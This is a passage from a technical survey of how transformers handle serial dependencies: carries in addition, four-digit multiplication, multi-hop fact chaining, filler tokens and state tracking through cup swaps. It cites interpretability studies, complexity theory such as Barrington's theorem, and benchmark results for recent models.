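If models add in this way, there may be no carry to find. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a task to locate a "carry-the-one" variable in models that add two-digit numbers, but cautions that the models may not have one. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds, and tests whether changing one circuit passes on a carry. The experiment takes a sum without carries, 347 + 231 = 578, and replaces the activity of its units circuit with that from 347 + 415 = 762, where the units produce a carry. An answer of 582 rather than 572 would mean that the carry came with the new units digit.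 Dalton reports that interventions of this kind failed to adjust the carries properly.

Dalton could read the carries from Olmo-3's activations with probes but could not reliably control them. One method of swapping activations between sums with opposite carries produced the predicted answer in only 1.6% to 12.5% of 64 test cases, depending on the training stage, and another method never did. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the carry, but not that the model uses it to compute the answer.

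### Multiplying four digits by four

In multiplication, several products meet in the same column, and the carries can be much larger than 1. Number the digits of the two factors a₀, a₁, … and b₀, b₁, …, starting from the units. The products that belong to column k add up to

sₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ, over all i and j with i + j = k.

Let rₖ₋₁ be the carry from the column to the right, with r₋₁ = 0. The running total is tₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁. Its last digit, tₖ mod 10, goes into the answer, and rₖ = ⌊tₖ/10⌋ is the next carry. The columns for 47 × 86 = 4042 are as follows.

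| Column | Products | Carry in | Running total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7×6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 4×6 + 7×8 = 80 | 4 | 84 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 4×8 = 32 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | none | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Multiplication is provably harder than addition for constant-depth circuits, because it can be used to count. For example, 10110 × 11111 = 112332210, and the middle digit, 3, is the number of ones in 10110. (With more than nine ones, zeros between the digits keep the counts apart.) A circuit that multiplies can therefore compute parity, which AC0 circuits cannot do, so multiplication is not in AC0. It is in TC0, though, because constant-depth circuits with majority gates can add many numbers. So multiplication is not inherently serial for a transformer with logarithmic precision.

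Small transformers fail to learn four-digit multiplication from standard training on questions and answers. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer model with four attention heads per layer this way on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, about one in a thousand of all possible pairs. It got less than 1% of the products right, although about 81% of the individual digits were correct. A model with 12 layers and eight heads did no better.

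The same two-layer network reached 100% with a method called implicit chain of thought. At first, each training example includes the partial products and running sums between the question and the answer. With each pass through the data, the researchers delete eight more tokens from the start of these steps, until only the question and the answer are left. The finished model answers without writing any steps. Two layers are therefore enough for products of this size, and standard training fails because the network doesn't learn how to compute them.

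#### How the successful model multiplies

Bai and colleagues then examined what the successful model had learned. They changed one input digit at a time and measured the effect on each digit of the answer. Each answer digit in the successful model responded to all the input digits it should depend on, while the middle answer digits in the standard model failed to respond to some of them. Probes could also read the running total tₖ far more accurately from the successful model than from the standard one.

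The attention patterns show how the model gathers the products. To compute the third digit from the right, c₂, the model needs a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, as well as the carry from the lower columns. At the position of the input digit b₂, one first-layer head attends to a₁ and b₁ and another attends to a₀ and b₂, so that position stores information about two of the products. The position of b₀ stores a₂b₀, and the position of the first answer digit stores the pairs that determine the carry. When the model writes c₂, second-layer heads retrieve this information from these positions.

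The connections form a shallow tree, with pairs of digits at the bottom and an answer digit at the top. The first layer can store many products at different positions at once, so the model does not have to compute them one after another. Internally, the model represents the ten digits as the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. This arrangement resembles the circles found in larger models.

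#### The middle digits

The standard model learns the two lowest digits of the answer, c₀ and c₁, and the highest, c₇, almost immediately. It then learns c₂, but never c₃ to c₆. Only the errors on these middle digits are left to drive training, but they stop shrinking. Bai and colleagues conclude that the model is stuck in a local optimum, where no small change to the weights improves it, and that it lacks the necessary connections between distant digits.

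The model already read and wrote the lowest digits first, so reversing the digit order is not enough to prevent this. When adding, the model can infer the carry from the digits it has already written. Those digits give much less information about the carry in multiplication, because each is only the last digit of a running total, and the carry can be as large as 35 when both numbers have four digits. The model has to work out the rest from the products of input digits. For c₃, there are ten such products, involving all eight input digits.

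Partial progress may also earn little reward, as with parities over hidden subsets. A model that has found three of the four products in a column still has a poor idea of the last digit of their sum. The repair that Bai and colleagues found fits this explanation. They attached a small linear readout to two of the second-layer heads and trained it to predict the running total tₖ while the model wrote cₖ. The training loss became

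L = L_LM + λ · L_aux,

where L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token, L_aux is the average squared error of the predicted totals, and λ sets its weight. The two-layer model then reached 99% accuracy without ever seeing written working. Squared error on the total rewards partial progress, because each product that the model takes into account brings the prediction closer.

This fix requires trainers to know which intermediate quantity matters, and it covers only one size of problem. The claim that scale does not help is also weaker than it sounds, since Bai and colleagues themselves cite a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters that levelled off at 95% accuracy. In a 2024 experiment, Qiu and colleagues raised accuracy on five-digit by five-digit products from 0% to 99.9% by training on easier problems first, balancing the examples better, adding layers and reversing the output.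 Standard training fails for this small network and this data, but these results do not show that it must fail in general.

### The same problem on a grid

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the long-range dependency is a "mirage" produced by writing the numbers in a line and giving them to a model with a fixed number of layers. Wei instead lays out two binary numbers as a grid in which the cell in row i and column j holds the product aᵢbⱼ. At each step, the values outside the first column move one row down and one column to the left, so every product ends up in row i + j of the first column. Each cell there keeps the remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the next row. Once the values stop changing, the first column contains the answer.

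Every update uses only a cell and its immediate neighbours. A network with 321 parameters learned the rule from numbers of 2 to 6 bits and then multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits, 683 times the longest training length. It made no errors on the random pairs that Wei tried, 50 at each length above 16 bits.

Wei's network solves an easier problem than the one the two-layer transformer failed to learn. Its grid starts with all the products already computed and those that must be added together on the same diagonal, whereas the attention tree had to learn which digits to pair. As with parity, Wei trained the network on the correct next state, so it never had to discover useful intermediate values. Using binary digits also makes the task simpler.

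The number of steps also grows with the length of the numbers, reaching 4,106 for 4,096 bits. The layout replaces a few long connections with a long series of short ones. Wei reasonably does not count information that moves from cell to cell as a long-range dependency, but a transformer cannot replace long connections this way within one forward pass.

The grid does not help every model. Wei trained three small transformers on it, and all of them learned to predict a single step perfectly. But their accuracy fell to zero when they applied the step repeatedly to numbers longer than those in training. Wei attributes this to softmax attention, whose weights depend on the size of the grid.

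A model that never sees the whole layout avoids this problem. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) trained a vision-language model with 0.8 billion parameters to do arithmetic on a picture of a worksheet. In each forward pass, the model sees three cells, usually one column, and outputs a digit, a carry and the next operation. Ordinary software writes the results on the sheet and moves to the next cells. The procedures can produce only 2,446 different views, so Mohsenvand could test the model on all of them, and it made no errors.

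A computer-checked proof shows that if a model is right on every view and the surrounding software works correctly, the model is right on numbers of any length, including those with carries that random tests almost never contain. On 220 test sums and products, the trained model made no errors, while the original model got 23 right when it answered directly.

Part of the dependency is inherent in the task. In ordinary decimal notation, the first digit of a sum can depend on the last digits of both inputs, and rearranging the digits doesn't change that. Working out the carries one after another is a feature of the schoolbook procedure, since constant-depth circuits can both add and multiply. How hard the task is to learn depends heavily on the layout, the order in which digits are written, and whether training rewards useful intermediate results. Wei is therefore right that a long carry chain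 is weak evidence of a fundamental limit, but "mirage" goes too far because the task still requires combining information from distant digits.

### Long multiplication without tools in 2026

Current models multiply far better than these small networks, mainly when they can write out their working. Yuntian Deng, who worked on the four-digit study with Bai, told AIhub that GPT-4o struggled even with four-digit multiplication, while OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, struggled beyond nine digits. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5's multiplication accuracy, judged on the first 15 significant digits, rose from 14.2% with minimal reasoning to 97.8% with maximal reasoning. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 products right in an informal test, *LLM Mental Math*, including five attempts at a nine-digit by nine-digit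 product that no model had solved a year earlier.

Mohsenvand tested newer models on 31 October 2026, with reasoning on and a limit of 32,768 tokens. The described set-up includes no calculator or code. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each got all 120 products right, including 20 products of two 20-digit numbers. The open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched them, but four other open models solved only 2 to 7 of the 20 longest products. Most of the open models' errors came from running out of tokens, though Gemma 4 31B more often finished with a wrong answer.

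Models remain much weaker when they answer directly. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested models without letting them write any working. Most got over 90% of three-digit products right, but five-digit products were too hard. Qwen3.5-397B, with ten solved examples in the prompt, got 90.6% of four-digit products right, which was one of the better results. The small network managed only 1% after standard training, so large models have learned, up to a point, to combine many products without writing them down.

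The frontier models in Mohsenvand's test made errors only in additions of 300 or 1,000 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol got 3 of these 40 sums wrong, Claude Opus 5.5 got 4 wrong and Gemini 4 Argon got 13 wrong. Nine of Gemini's failures came from running out of tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 finished well within the token limit, and their wrong answers looked like their correct ones but had between 1 and 637 wrong digits.

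## Questions that chain several facts

Circuits can work out all the carries in an addition at once, even when one carry triggers the next. It is harder to find such a shortcut for a question like "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The inventor Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Researchers call each lookup a hop, so this is a two-hop question, and 86 is its intermediate answer. The question doesn't mention 86, so even someone who knows the periodic table by heart has to find Tesla's age at death first.

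When asked which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death, a model that writes out its reasoning can write "86" and look up the element in a later forward pass. A model that must answer at once has to do both lookups in a single forward pass, which researchers call latent reasoning. If it finds Tesla's age in layer 20, a later layer has to supply the name of element 86. If the model stores that fact only in layer 10, it can't use the number to look up the element, because layer 10 has already run.

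To name the element whose atomic number equals Tesla's age at death, a model needs two facts stored in its weights, that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. The prompt doesn't mention element 86, so the model has to find the number before it can look up the name. A prompt can also state the facts itself, for example that Ana's manager is Ben and that Ben lives in Lima, and then ask where Ana's manager lives. Each fact in a prompt has its own position in the input, so the model can process all of them at the same time.

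### How many layers a chain needs

Suppose a prompt lists everyone's mother and everyone's profession, then asks for the profession of John's mother. If g(x) is the mother of x and f(y) is the profession of y, the answer is f(g(John)), so the task is function composition. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved that a single attention layer can't do this reliably when the lists are long enough.

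Their proof involves three people. Xavier has the question x, Grace knows g, and Faye knows f. Grace and Faye may send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace can send g(x). Faye doesn't know which value of f Xavier will need, so she has to send her whole list of values. There are nⁿ functions from n items to n items, so describing one takes n log₂ n bits. If Faye sends fewer, at least two lists produce the same message, and Xavier can't tell which one she has.

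In a single attention layer, the tokens that describe f are in Faye's position. Each head outputs a fraction, to which these tokens contribute d numbers in the numerator and one in the denominator, where d is the length of the head's output. With H heads and p bits per number, only H(d+1)p bits about f reach the position that gives the answer. If this is less than n log₂ n, the error rate over random functions and questions is at least

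R / (3n log₂ n), where R = n log₂ n − H(d+1)p.

For a layer with 32 heads, d = 128 and 16-bit numbers, the limit starts to apply at about 5,300 people. With 10,000 people, the layer gets at least one question in six wrong. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (2024) proves a limit for one layer that holds at any numerical precision.

Real models have dozens of layers. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) extended the result to L layers and a chain of L steps. Each step in the task uses the previous result and a new value from the question, so i₁ = f₁(w₁), i₂ = f₂(w₂, i₁), and so on. A language model with L layers can't solve the task if H·d·p is at most n^(2^(−4L)), where n is now the length of the prompt, but a small model with L + 1 layers can. Unlike the claims that rest on TC0 ≠ NC1, this theorem needs no unproved assumption,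 because the proof uses the fact that positions in a language model can't attend to later ones.

However, for two layers of the size above, the theorem applies only to prompts of at least 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ tokens, far longer than any realistic prompt.

The task is hard because the values w₂, w₃ and so on come at the end of the prompt. The positions that describe the functions come earlier and can't attend to these values, so they can't combine steps in advance. Chen and colleagues note that about log L layers are enough in an encoder, where every position can attend to the whole input.

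The doubling method from the signpost example can give the same saving on simple chains, with each fact's position acting as a helper. If Ana reports to Ben, Ben to Cem, Cem to Dia and Dia to Eli, the position for Ana's fact links her to Cem after the first round and to Eli after the second. Following k links takes about log₂ k rounds, each with a fixed number of layers. A language model also needs the facts in a suitable order, because no position can use information from later ones.

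This method doesn't work for facts stored in the weights, because no position can look up Ben's fact before the model has identified Ben. The model can either look up one fact after another or memorise the combinations. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on questions with two, three and four hops. The number of layers required grew in proportion to the number of hops, and the amount of training data required grew exponentially. Training on a curriculum reduced the need for data but did not remove it.

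Yao and colleagues tested three chain lengths, which are too few to show whether the required depth grows linearly or logarithmically, but they also give a theoretical reason why it must grow linearly. The amount of data needed may grow exponentially because the number of possible questions does. With 20 relations to choose from at each hop, there are 400 combinations for two hops and 160,000 for four.

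### Facts in the prompt

Current models can follow short chains of facts in a prompt without writing out the intermediate steps. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models in October 2026 with reasoning switched off. They built chains of one to six facts from Wikidata and replaced all the names with invented ones so that the models could not answer from memory. Each prompt also contained 16 decoy chains with the same relations.

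The DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models got every two-hop question right and at least 94% of three-hop questions. Kimi's accuracy fell to 81% at four hops, 58% at five and 29% at six. DeepSeek's fell to chance at five hops and Nemotron's at six. Doubling would cover six links in three rounds, and a model with dozens of layers should be able to do six lookups even one at a time. Limited depth alone is therefore unlikely to explain the decline.

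Accuracy falls much sooner when the facts form a network. In another test, Detkov and colleagues listed the connections in a random graph of 50 to 60 nodes, with about three connections per node. The same three models could name a neighbour of a given node 99% to 100% of the time, but they could name a node exactly two hops away only 9% to 40% of the time, and one exactly three hops away 12% to 24% of the time. Picking a node at random would succeed about 14% of the time at two hops and 25% at three. This task is harder than following a longer chain because the model has to follow several branches and rule out nodes that it could reach in fewer steps.

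Before further training in conversation or reasoning, models can fail at two hops even with a simple chain. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained transformers and other language models with up to 8 billion parameters on at least a trillion tokens of text, then tested them at this stage. The prompt gave the birth years of three people and said that three others were each born in the same year as one of them. The model had to work out when one of those three others was born.

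Guessing among the three years scores 33.3%. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did clearly better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. With the same amount of unrelated text, transformers retrieved a directly stated year at least 99.5% of the time.

The largest of these transformers has 32 layers, more than enough for two lookups. In Allen-Zhu's smaller experiments, a transformer with fewer than 100 million parameters, helped by a small component that mixes neighbouring tokens, learned multi-hop retrieval almost perfectly when its training data included examples of it. The large models probably failed because ordinary web text contains too few such examples, and Allen-Zhu recommends adding them early in training.

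Repeating the prompt can help too. In January 2026, when the prompt repeated the problem and tables several times, Claude Opus 4.5 followed two or three links through the tables without error and got over 75% of four-link questions right. The later copies of the tables come after the question, so the model can use the question when it processes them. This may make it work more like an encoder.

### Facts recalled from memory

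A correct answer from memory doesn't prove that a model made both lookups. If a person's name and the final answer often occur together in the training text, the model can learn to associate them directly. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2025) introduced SOCRATES, a test designed to exclude this. It leaves out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training, as well as cases where a model could guess. On the remaining questions, the best models combined the facts successfully 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year, as in a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born.

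The Tesla question belongs to a newer set, from January 2026, in which many intermediate answers are numbers. A number might lead to an element, a US state or an award winner, and then to the state's flower or the winner's birth year. Always giving the most common answer scores below 5%. Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single lookups right, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing.

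Direct answers were much less accurate, but they had improved since GPT-4. GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34%. Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. The low score for years in SOCRATES therefore isn't due to a general inability to use a number as an intermediate answer.

Chaining facts is much harder for transformers than recalling several at once. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 89% of questions that asked for the sum of two numerical facts, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death. It could look up both facts in parallel. When similar questions asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, accuracy dropped to 36%. For Claude Opus 4.5, it dropped from 85.7% to 7.3%. The extra lookup is easy on its own, but it can't start until the model has the sum.

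Detkov and colleagues found a similar weakness in the open models. They counted only chains whose individual facts the model knew, and excluded those it could answer through a direct link. When the models worked from memory, their accuracy was 37% to 64% at two hops and at most 12% at four or more. They scored far higher when the facts were in the prompt.

The models did best when the prompt stated the facts under their real names. At six hops, they scored 36% to 71% with real names, compared with 4% to 29% with invented names and 2% to 6% from memory alone. Models may find facts in the prompt more easily when they already know them, although real names also make guessing easier.

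### Facts that a model has never combined

To rule out memorised answers, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on invented facts. The facts formed 693 chains, such as Russ being married to Hay and Hay being born in a city called Showing, but the models were trained on each fact individually. For 450 of the chains, the training data also contained two-hop questions with answers, so that the models could learn to combine facts. On the other 243 chains, the models knew both facts and could usually combine them in writing, but their direct answers were no better than chance.

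Llama 3 8B did answer some two-hop questions directly when both facts had appeared in the same training document, or when the prompt stated them. It also had some success when only the first fact was invented. For example, Balesni and colleagues trained it on the statement that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across many such questions, the model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered the two-hop question correctly and directly about 20% of the time. It cannot have memorised these answers, because the fictional people were not in its original training data.

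In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. Some of these people also appeared in text that combined two facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. After fine-tuning, the models correctly answered up to 76% of two-hop questions about people in this group who were not in the fine-tuning data. For people who had appeared only in separate biographies, the models answered 1% to 2% correctly, even in a version where they could recall 97% of the individual facts.

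Combined text helped by itself only when it left out the friend's name. Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can combine facts about a person only if it has seen combined facts about that person in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. This condition is too strict, because a model could combine facts about the fictional Scala fan even though no text had ever done so.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 artificial facts. The training data included two-hop questions, which chain two facts, but these used only 95% of the facts. The model saw the other 5% only on their own. After long training, it could answer new two-hop questions even when the first fact came from the 5%, but accuracy stayed near chance when the second fact did.

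The important condition, then, is that the model has practised using the second fact as a second step. Ordinary text probably gives a lot of this practice with facts about Scala, since writers often refer to things indirectly, but Hay's birthplace had never served as a second step in training. The same is true of Karmim and colleagues' second group, whose friends and enemies all came from within the group.

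### Where the second lookup fails

The simplest mechanical explanation is that the intermediate answer arrives too late. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) summarises experiments by Biran and colleagues, who located the intermediate answer in early layers and the second lookup in later ones. When they copied activations from a later layer back into an earlier one, giving the model another chance to process them, they corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers.

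Lateness does not seem to be the only problem, because storing the facts in the right order did not solve it. Balesni and colleagues trained roughly the first twelve layers of Llama 3 8B on the first facts and the next twelve on the second facts, but direct answers remained close to chance. They also point out that if models spread facts evenly over their layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order by luck, so accuracy should be around 50% without any intervention.

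They suspect a mismatch between two forms of the same name. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output. When it learns where Hay was born, it reads "Hay" as an input. A two-hop question requires the model to use the output form as an input, but training on separate facts never makes the two forms compatible.

Zhang and colleagues found evidence for such a mismatch in their eight-layer network. By layer 5, the network had usually found the intermediate answer to a two-hop question. For a single-fact question, the final answer was already present at that depth, and the remaining layers turned it into an output token with a nearly linear transformation. Training on single facts had therefore trained the upper layers to output answers, but not to look up new ones.

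To fix this, they gave the top four layers the same weights as the bottom four, so the network ran the same block twice. Accuracy rose from near chance to 97% when only the second fact came from the 5%, and to 84% when both facts did. On facts written in ordinary language, two looped networks reached 74% to 79% and 62% to 66%. A looped network still has eight layers of computation, so extra depth can't explain the improvement.

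Looping doesn't show which of the two explanations is right, because it also gives the network a second chance to read facts stored in its lower layers, which would fix late lookups as well as mismatched forms. The failed attempt to put the facts in order is better evidence that mismatch is at least part of the problem. However, that evidence comes from fine-tuning on invented facts, which may not resemble how models acquire most of their knowledge.

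Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, dispute the assumption in both explanations that models work through a chain one hop at a time. They read intermediate and final answers from the activations of GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions that the models had answered correctly. On average, in Llama's four-hop questions, the final answer became readable at the end of the question in layer 4.2, while the first intermediate answer became readable at the name of the starting entity in layer 5.6. They found no reversal on two-hop questions. In their account, early layers recall many related facts at once, and later attention layers pick out the answer.

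This may describe how models guess more than how they chain facts. Llama 3 8B got 41% of these four-hop questions right when it knew all the individual facts. The much larger models in *ImplicitHop* got at most 12% right on questions that Detkov and colleagues had screened for shortcuts. So the wording of many of the questions given to Llama probably makes the answer likely before the model has followed the chain. Liu and colleagues themselves connect early recall with shortcuts, and find that early recall influences the answer more in GPT-J, the weaker of their two models.

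### Why filler tokens help

Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly when the prompt ended with the numbers from 1 to 300, which contain no information about the question. Without this filler, it answered 46% and 18% correctly. The improvement is puzzling because filler tokens allow more parallel computation but add no depth.

Google provides no way to switch off the Gemini model's reasoning, so the tester wrote the beginning of each answer for it, included 20 solved examples in the prompt, and counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong. This unusual set-up may have lowered the scores. The scores could also be too high if the model sometimes reasoned in text that the service did not return, but the tester put the chance of a significant overestimate from this at slightly under 10%. Replies were limited to 20 tokens, which left little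 room for hidden reasoning, and a model that was writing out its steps should have done better on four-hop questions.

Filler also helps models whose reasoning researchers can control. Brauer and colleagues tested the open models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 on short chains of equations, such as "ab = 51" and "da = 2ab − 21", followed by a question about 3da − 79. Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%. Dots, numbers and letters worked about equally well on a simpler task, but jumbled sequences helped less. The filler had to come after the question, so that the computation at the filler tokens could use the question.

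Brauer and colleagues then looked for intermediate values in DeepSeek's activations. Without filler, these values formed one after another at the answer position, with earlier steps in earlier layers. With 25 filler dots, the values appeared in the same order of layers, but across the filler positions. To test whether the model used these values, they replaced the activations at the filler positions with those from a similar problem. This raised the similar problem's answer from about 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of possible outputs, but the model gave that answer only 6% of the time.

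Filler therefore seems to work by giving the ordinary single-pass computation more positions to use. When DeepSeek failed to add two recalled facts correctly, both facts were still readable at the filler positions but their sum was missing, so the model failed at combining them. Extra positions may give a model more chances to get this unreliable step right without using more layers.

Gemini's scores fit this idea. A two-hop question has one handover, from the first fact to the second, and a three-hop question has two. If every handover succeeds independently with the same probability, three-hop accuracy should be the square of two-hop accuracy.

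| Model | Filler | Two hops | Three hops | Square of two-hop accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | none | 46% | 18% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 to 300 | 60% | 34% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4 | none | 17% | 5% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 to 300 | 31% | 7% | 10% |

Claude's three-hop scores are too close to guessing to test the rule, but Gemini's are close to the prediction with and without filler. A modest improvement in each handover from one fact to the next is enough to explain why three-hop accuracy nearly doubled.

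The rule doesn't hold for four-hop questions. If each of the three handovers succeeded 60% of the time, Gemini would answer about 22% of these questions correctly, but its actual accuracy is near chance. Either handovers become less reliable in later layers, or the model runs out of layers that can still look up a fact.

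## Tracking a state through a sequence of swaps

Suppose three cups stand in a row with a ball under the first. Someone swaps the first and second cups, then the second and third, and the ball ends up in third place. Each swap acts on the arrangement left by the earlier swaps, so the task has a serial dependency, like a chain of facts. But the cup game needs almost no knowledge, because following a thousand swaps requires knowing only how to follow one.

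State tracking means keeping a correct record of a system's state as updates arrive. When the updates are swaps of cups, whether a transformer can do this in one pass for sequences of any length depends on the number of cups. Constant-depth circuits can track up to four cups, but they can track five only if TC0 = NC1, which most theorists doubt.

### When the order of updates matters

Mathematicians describe such updates as a group, a set of operations in which any two combine to give an operation in the set, one operation (the identity) changes nothing, and every operation has an inverse that undoes it. The word problem of a group is to compute the product of a sequence of its elements. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, model state tracking as a word problem in which each element is an update and the product gives the final state. Parity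 is the smallest interesting example, where 0 is the identity and 1 flips the state.

Clock arithmetic is another example. If a clock shows 12 and the hand moves forward by 5, 9 and 4 hours, the total is 18, so the clock shows 6. The order of the moves makes no difference. A constant-depth circuit of majority gates can add up all the moves at once and take the remainder after dividing by 12.

The order of swaps matters. If three cups start in the order ABC, swapping the first two and then the last two gives BAC and then BCA. Doing the same swaps in the opposite order gives ACB and then CAB. Counting how often each swap occurs is therefore not enough to determine the final arrangement.

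*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) describes a constant-depth shortcut that still works for three cups. Every rearrangement of three cups is a rotation, in which all the cups move the same number of places round, possibly followed by one fixed swap. Each swap reverses the direction in which later rotations count. A circuit can track the cups in two stages that only involve counting. It first works out whether the number of swaps before each rotation is odd or even. It then adds up the rotations, counting those after an odd number of swaps as negative, and takes the remainder after dividing by 3.

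### Why the shortcut stops at five cups

The commutator of two operations g and h is the result of doing g, doing h, undoing g and then undoing h. If the order of g and h doesn't matter, everything cancels. With three cups, commutators produce only rotations, and the order of rotations doesn't matter, so a second round of commutators produces only the identity. In *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning*, Lyu, Liu and Yan (2026) explain the general test, which is to take all the operations that commutators can generate, then take the commutators of those, and so on.

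| Cups | All rearrangements | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 24 | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

A group is solvable if this process ends with the identity alone. The word problem of a solvable group can be split into a fixed number of counting stages, so it is in TC0. With five cups, the process stops at the 60 rearrangements that take an even number of swaps, which is why repeated counting fails. David Barrington's theorem from the 1980s makes it unlikely that any other constant-depth method would work.

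### Turning logic into swaps

Barrington proved that the word problem of any finite non-solvable group is as hard as any problem in NC1. His method turns a logical formula into a sequence of rearrangements of five objects. The sequence leaves every object in place if the formula is false, and moves each one to the next position in a cycle of five if it is true.

The main trick is to encode an AND gate. Suppose a sequence P represents the statement x. If x is true, P moves the objects along the cycle α, 1→2→3→4→5→1, where the numbers are places in the row. A second sequence Q represents y in the same way, with the cycle β, 1→3→5→4→2→1. To encode x AND y, we perform P, then Q, then undo P, then undo Q.

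- If x is false, P and its inverse do nothing, so Q and its inverse cancel.
- If y is false, P and its inverse cancel in the same way.
- If both are true, the result is the commutator of α and β. An object in place 1 goes to 2, then 1, then 5, then 3. Tracing the other places gives the cycle 1→3→2→5→4→1.

The combined sequence therefore represents x AND y. Performing P and then the inverse of α represents NOT x, because it leaves the objects in place if x is true and moves them round a cycle if x is false. AND and NOT are enough to build OR. Relabelling the places turns any five-step cycle into any other, so the output of one gate can serve as the input to the next.

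Each level of the formula makes the sequence four times as long, so a formula of depth c·log₂ n becomes a sequence of about n²ᶜ rearrangements, which is still polynomial. A constant-depth circuit that could track five cups could therefore solve every problem in NC1. Tracking one ball would be enough, because a five-step cycle moves every object, so the ball's position gives the answer. With four cups, the method fails after three nested ANDs, because the commutators are then all the identity.

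Random sequences of rearrangements are no easier to track than carefully chosen ones. Between each pair of updates, we can insert a random rearrangement and its inverse, then merge each of them with the neighbouring update. If we also add a random rearrangement at the end, the whole sequence looks random, but we can easily undo that last rearrangement to recover the original result. A circuit that solved most random sequences could therefore solve any sequence by a majority vote over many randomized versions of it.

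Lyu and colleagues apply Barrington's theorem to pictures of rotating objects and conclude that a vision transformer of fixed depth can't faithfully represent rotations in three dimensions. These include the 60 rotations of an icosahedron, which form the same group as the 60 even rearrangements of five objects. But the model's input is a picture of the object after all the rotations. It has to recognise the final orientation, not multiply the rotations together, so it is doubtful that the theorem applies.

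### Composing swaps in a tree

The obvious way to follow the cups is to use one layer per swap. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) points out that each new state is then in a higher layer than the last, until the model runs out of layers.

Combining the rearrangements in a tree takes far fewer layers. We can combine the first with the second and the third with the fourth at the same time, because grouping them differently doesn't change the product. For five cups, we can look up each product in a table of 120 × 120 entries.

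A transformer can combine the swaps for every position in parallel, doubling the number each position covers in every round, as in the signpost example. In the first round, each position combines its own swap with the one before it. In the second, it combines that result with the result from two positions earlier, so it covers four swaps. For a sequence of n swaps, every position holds the state at that point in the sequence after about log₂ n rounds.

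*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Bingbin Liu and colleagues, 2022) used such a construction, but it needed different weights for each input length, special position encodings, and a transformer without the usual connections that carry information past each layer. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) removed these restrictions. Its transformer repeats one block of layers about log₂ n times and has the same weights at every length. The main new technique lets attention layers divide small whole numbers, which helps route information between positions.

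By their calculation, 32 layers are enough for sequences of up to 107 updates, and 80 layers for about 440,000. The required depth is five layers plus four for each doubling of the length. Width is a poor substitute for depth, because it would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the sequence length if TC0 ≠ NC1.

As Mozer and colleagues note, the proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training can find them.

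### The methods that transformers learn

Li and colleagues trained language models on the word problems for three and five objects. They generated a million random sequences of 100 rearrangements, kept a tenth for analysis, and trained the models to give the current arrangement after every step. Most of the experiments started from Pythia-160M, a small open model with 12 layers.

To find out how the models worked, Li and colleagues changed the first rearrangement in a sequence. They then restored one layer's original activations at every position up to a certain point. If this brings back the original answer, the model still needs information from those positions. In a tree, information moves towards the final position in ever longer jumps, so the stretch of input that the model no longer needs grows exponentially from layer to layer.

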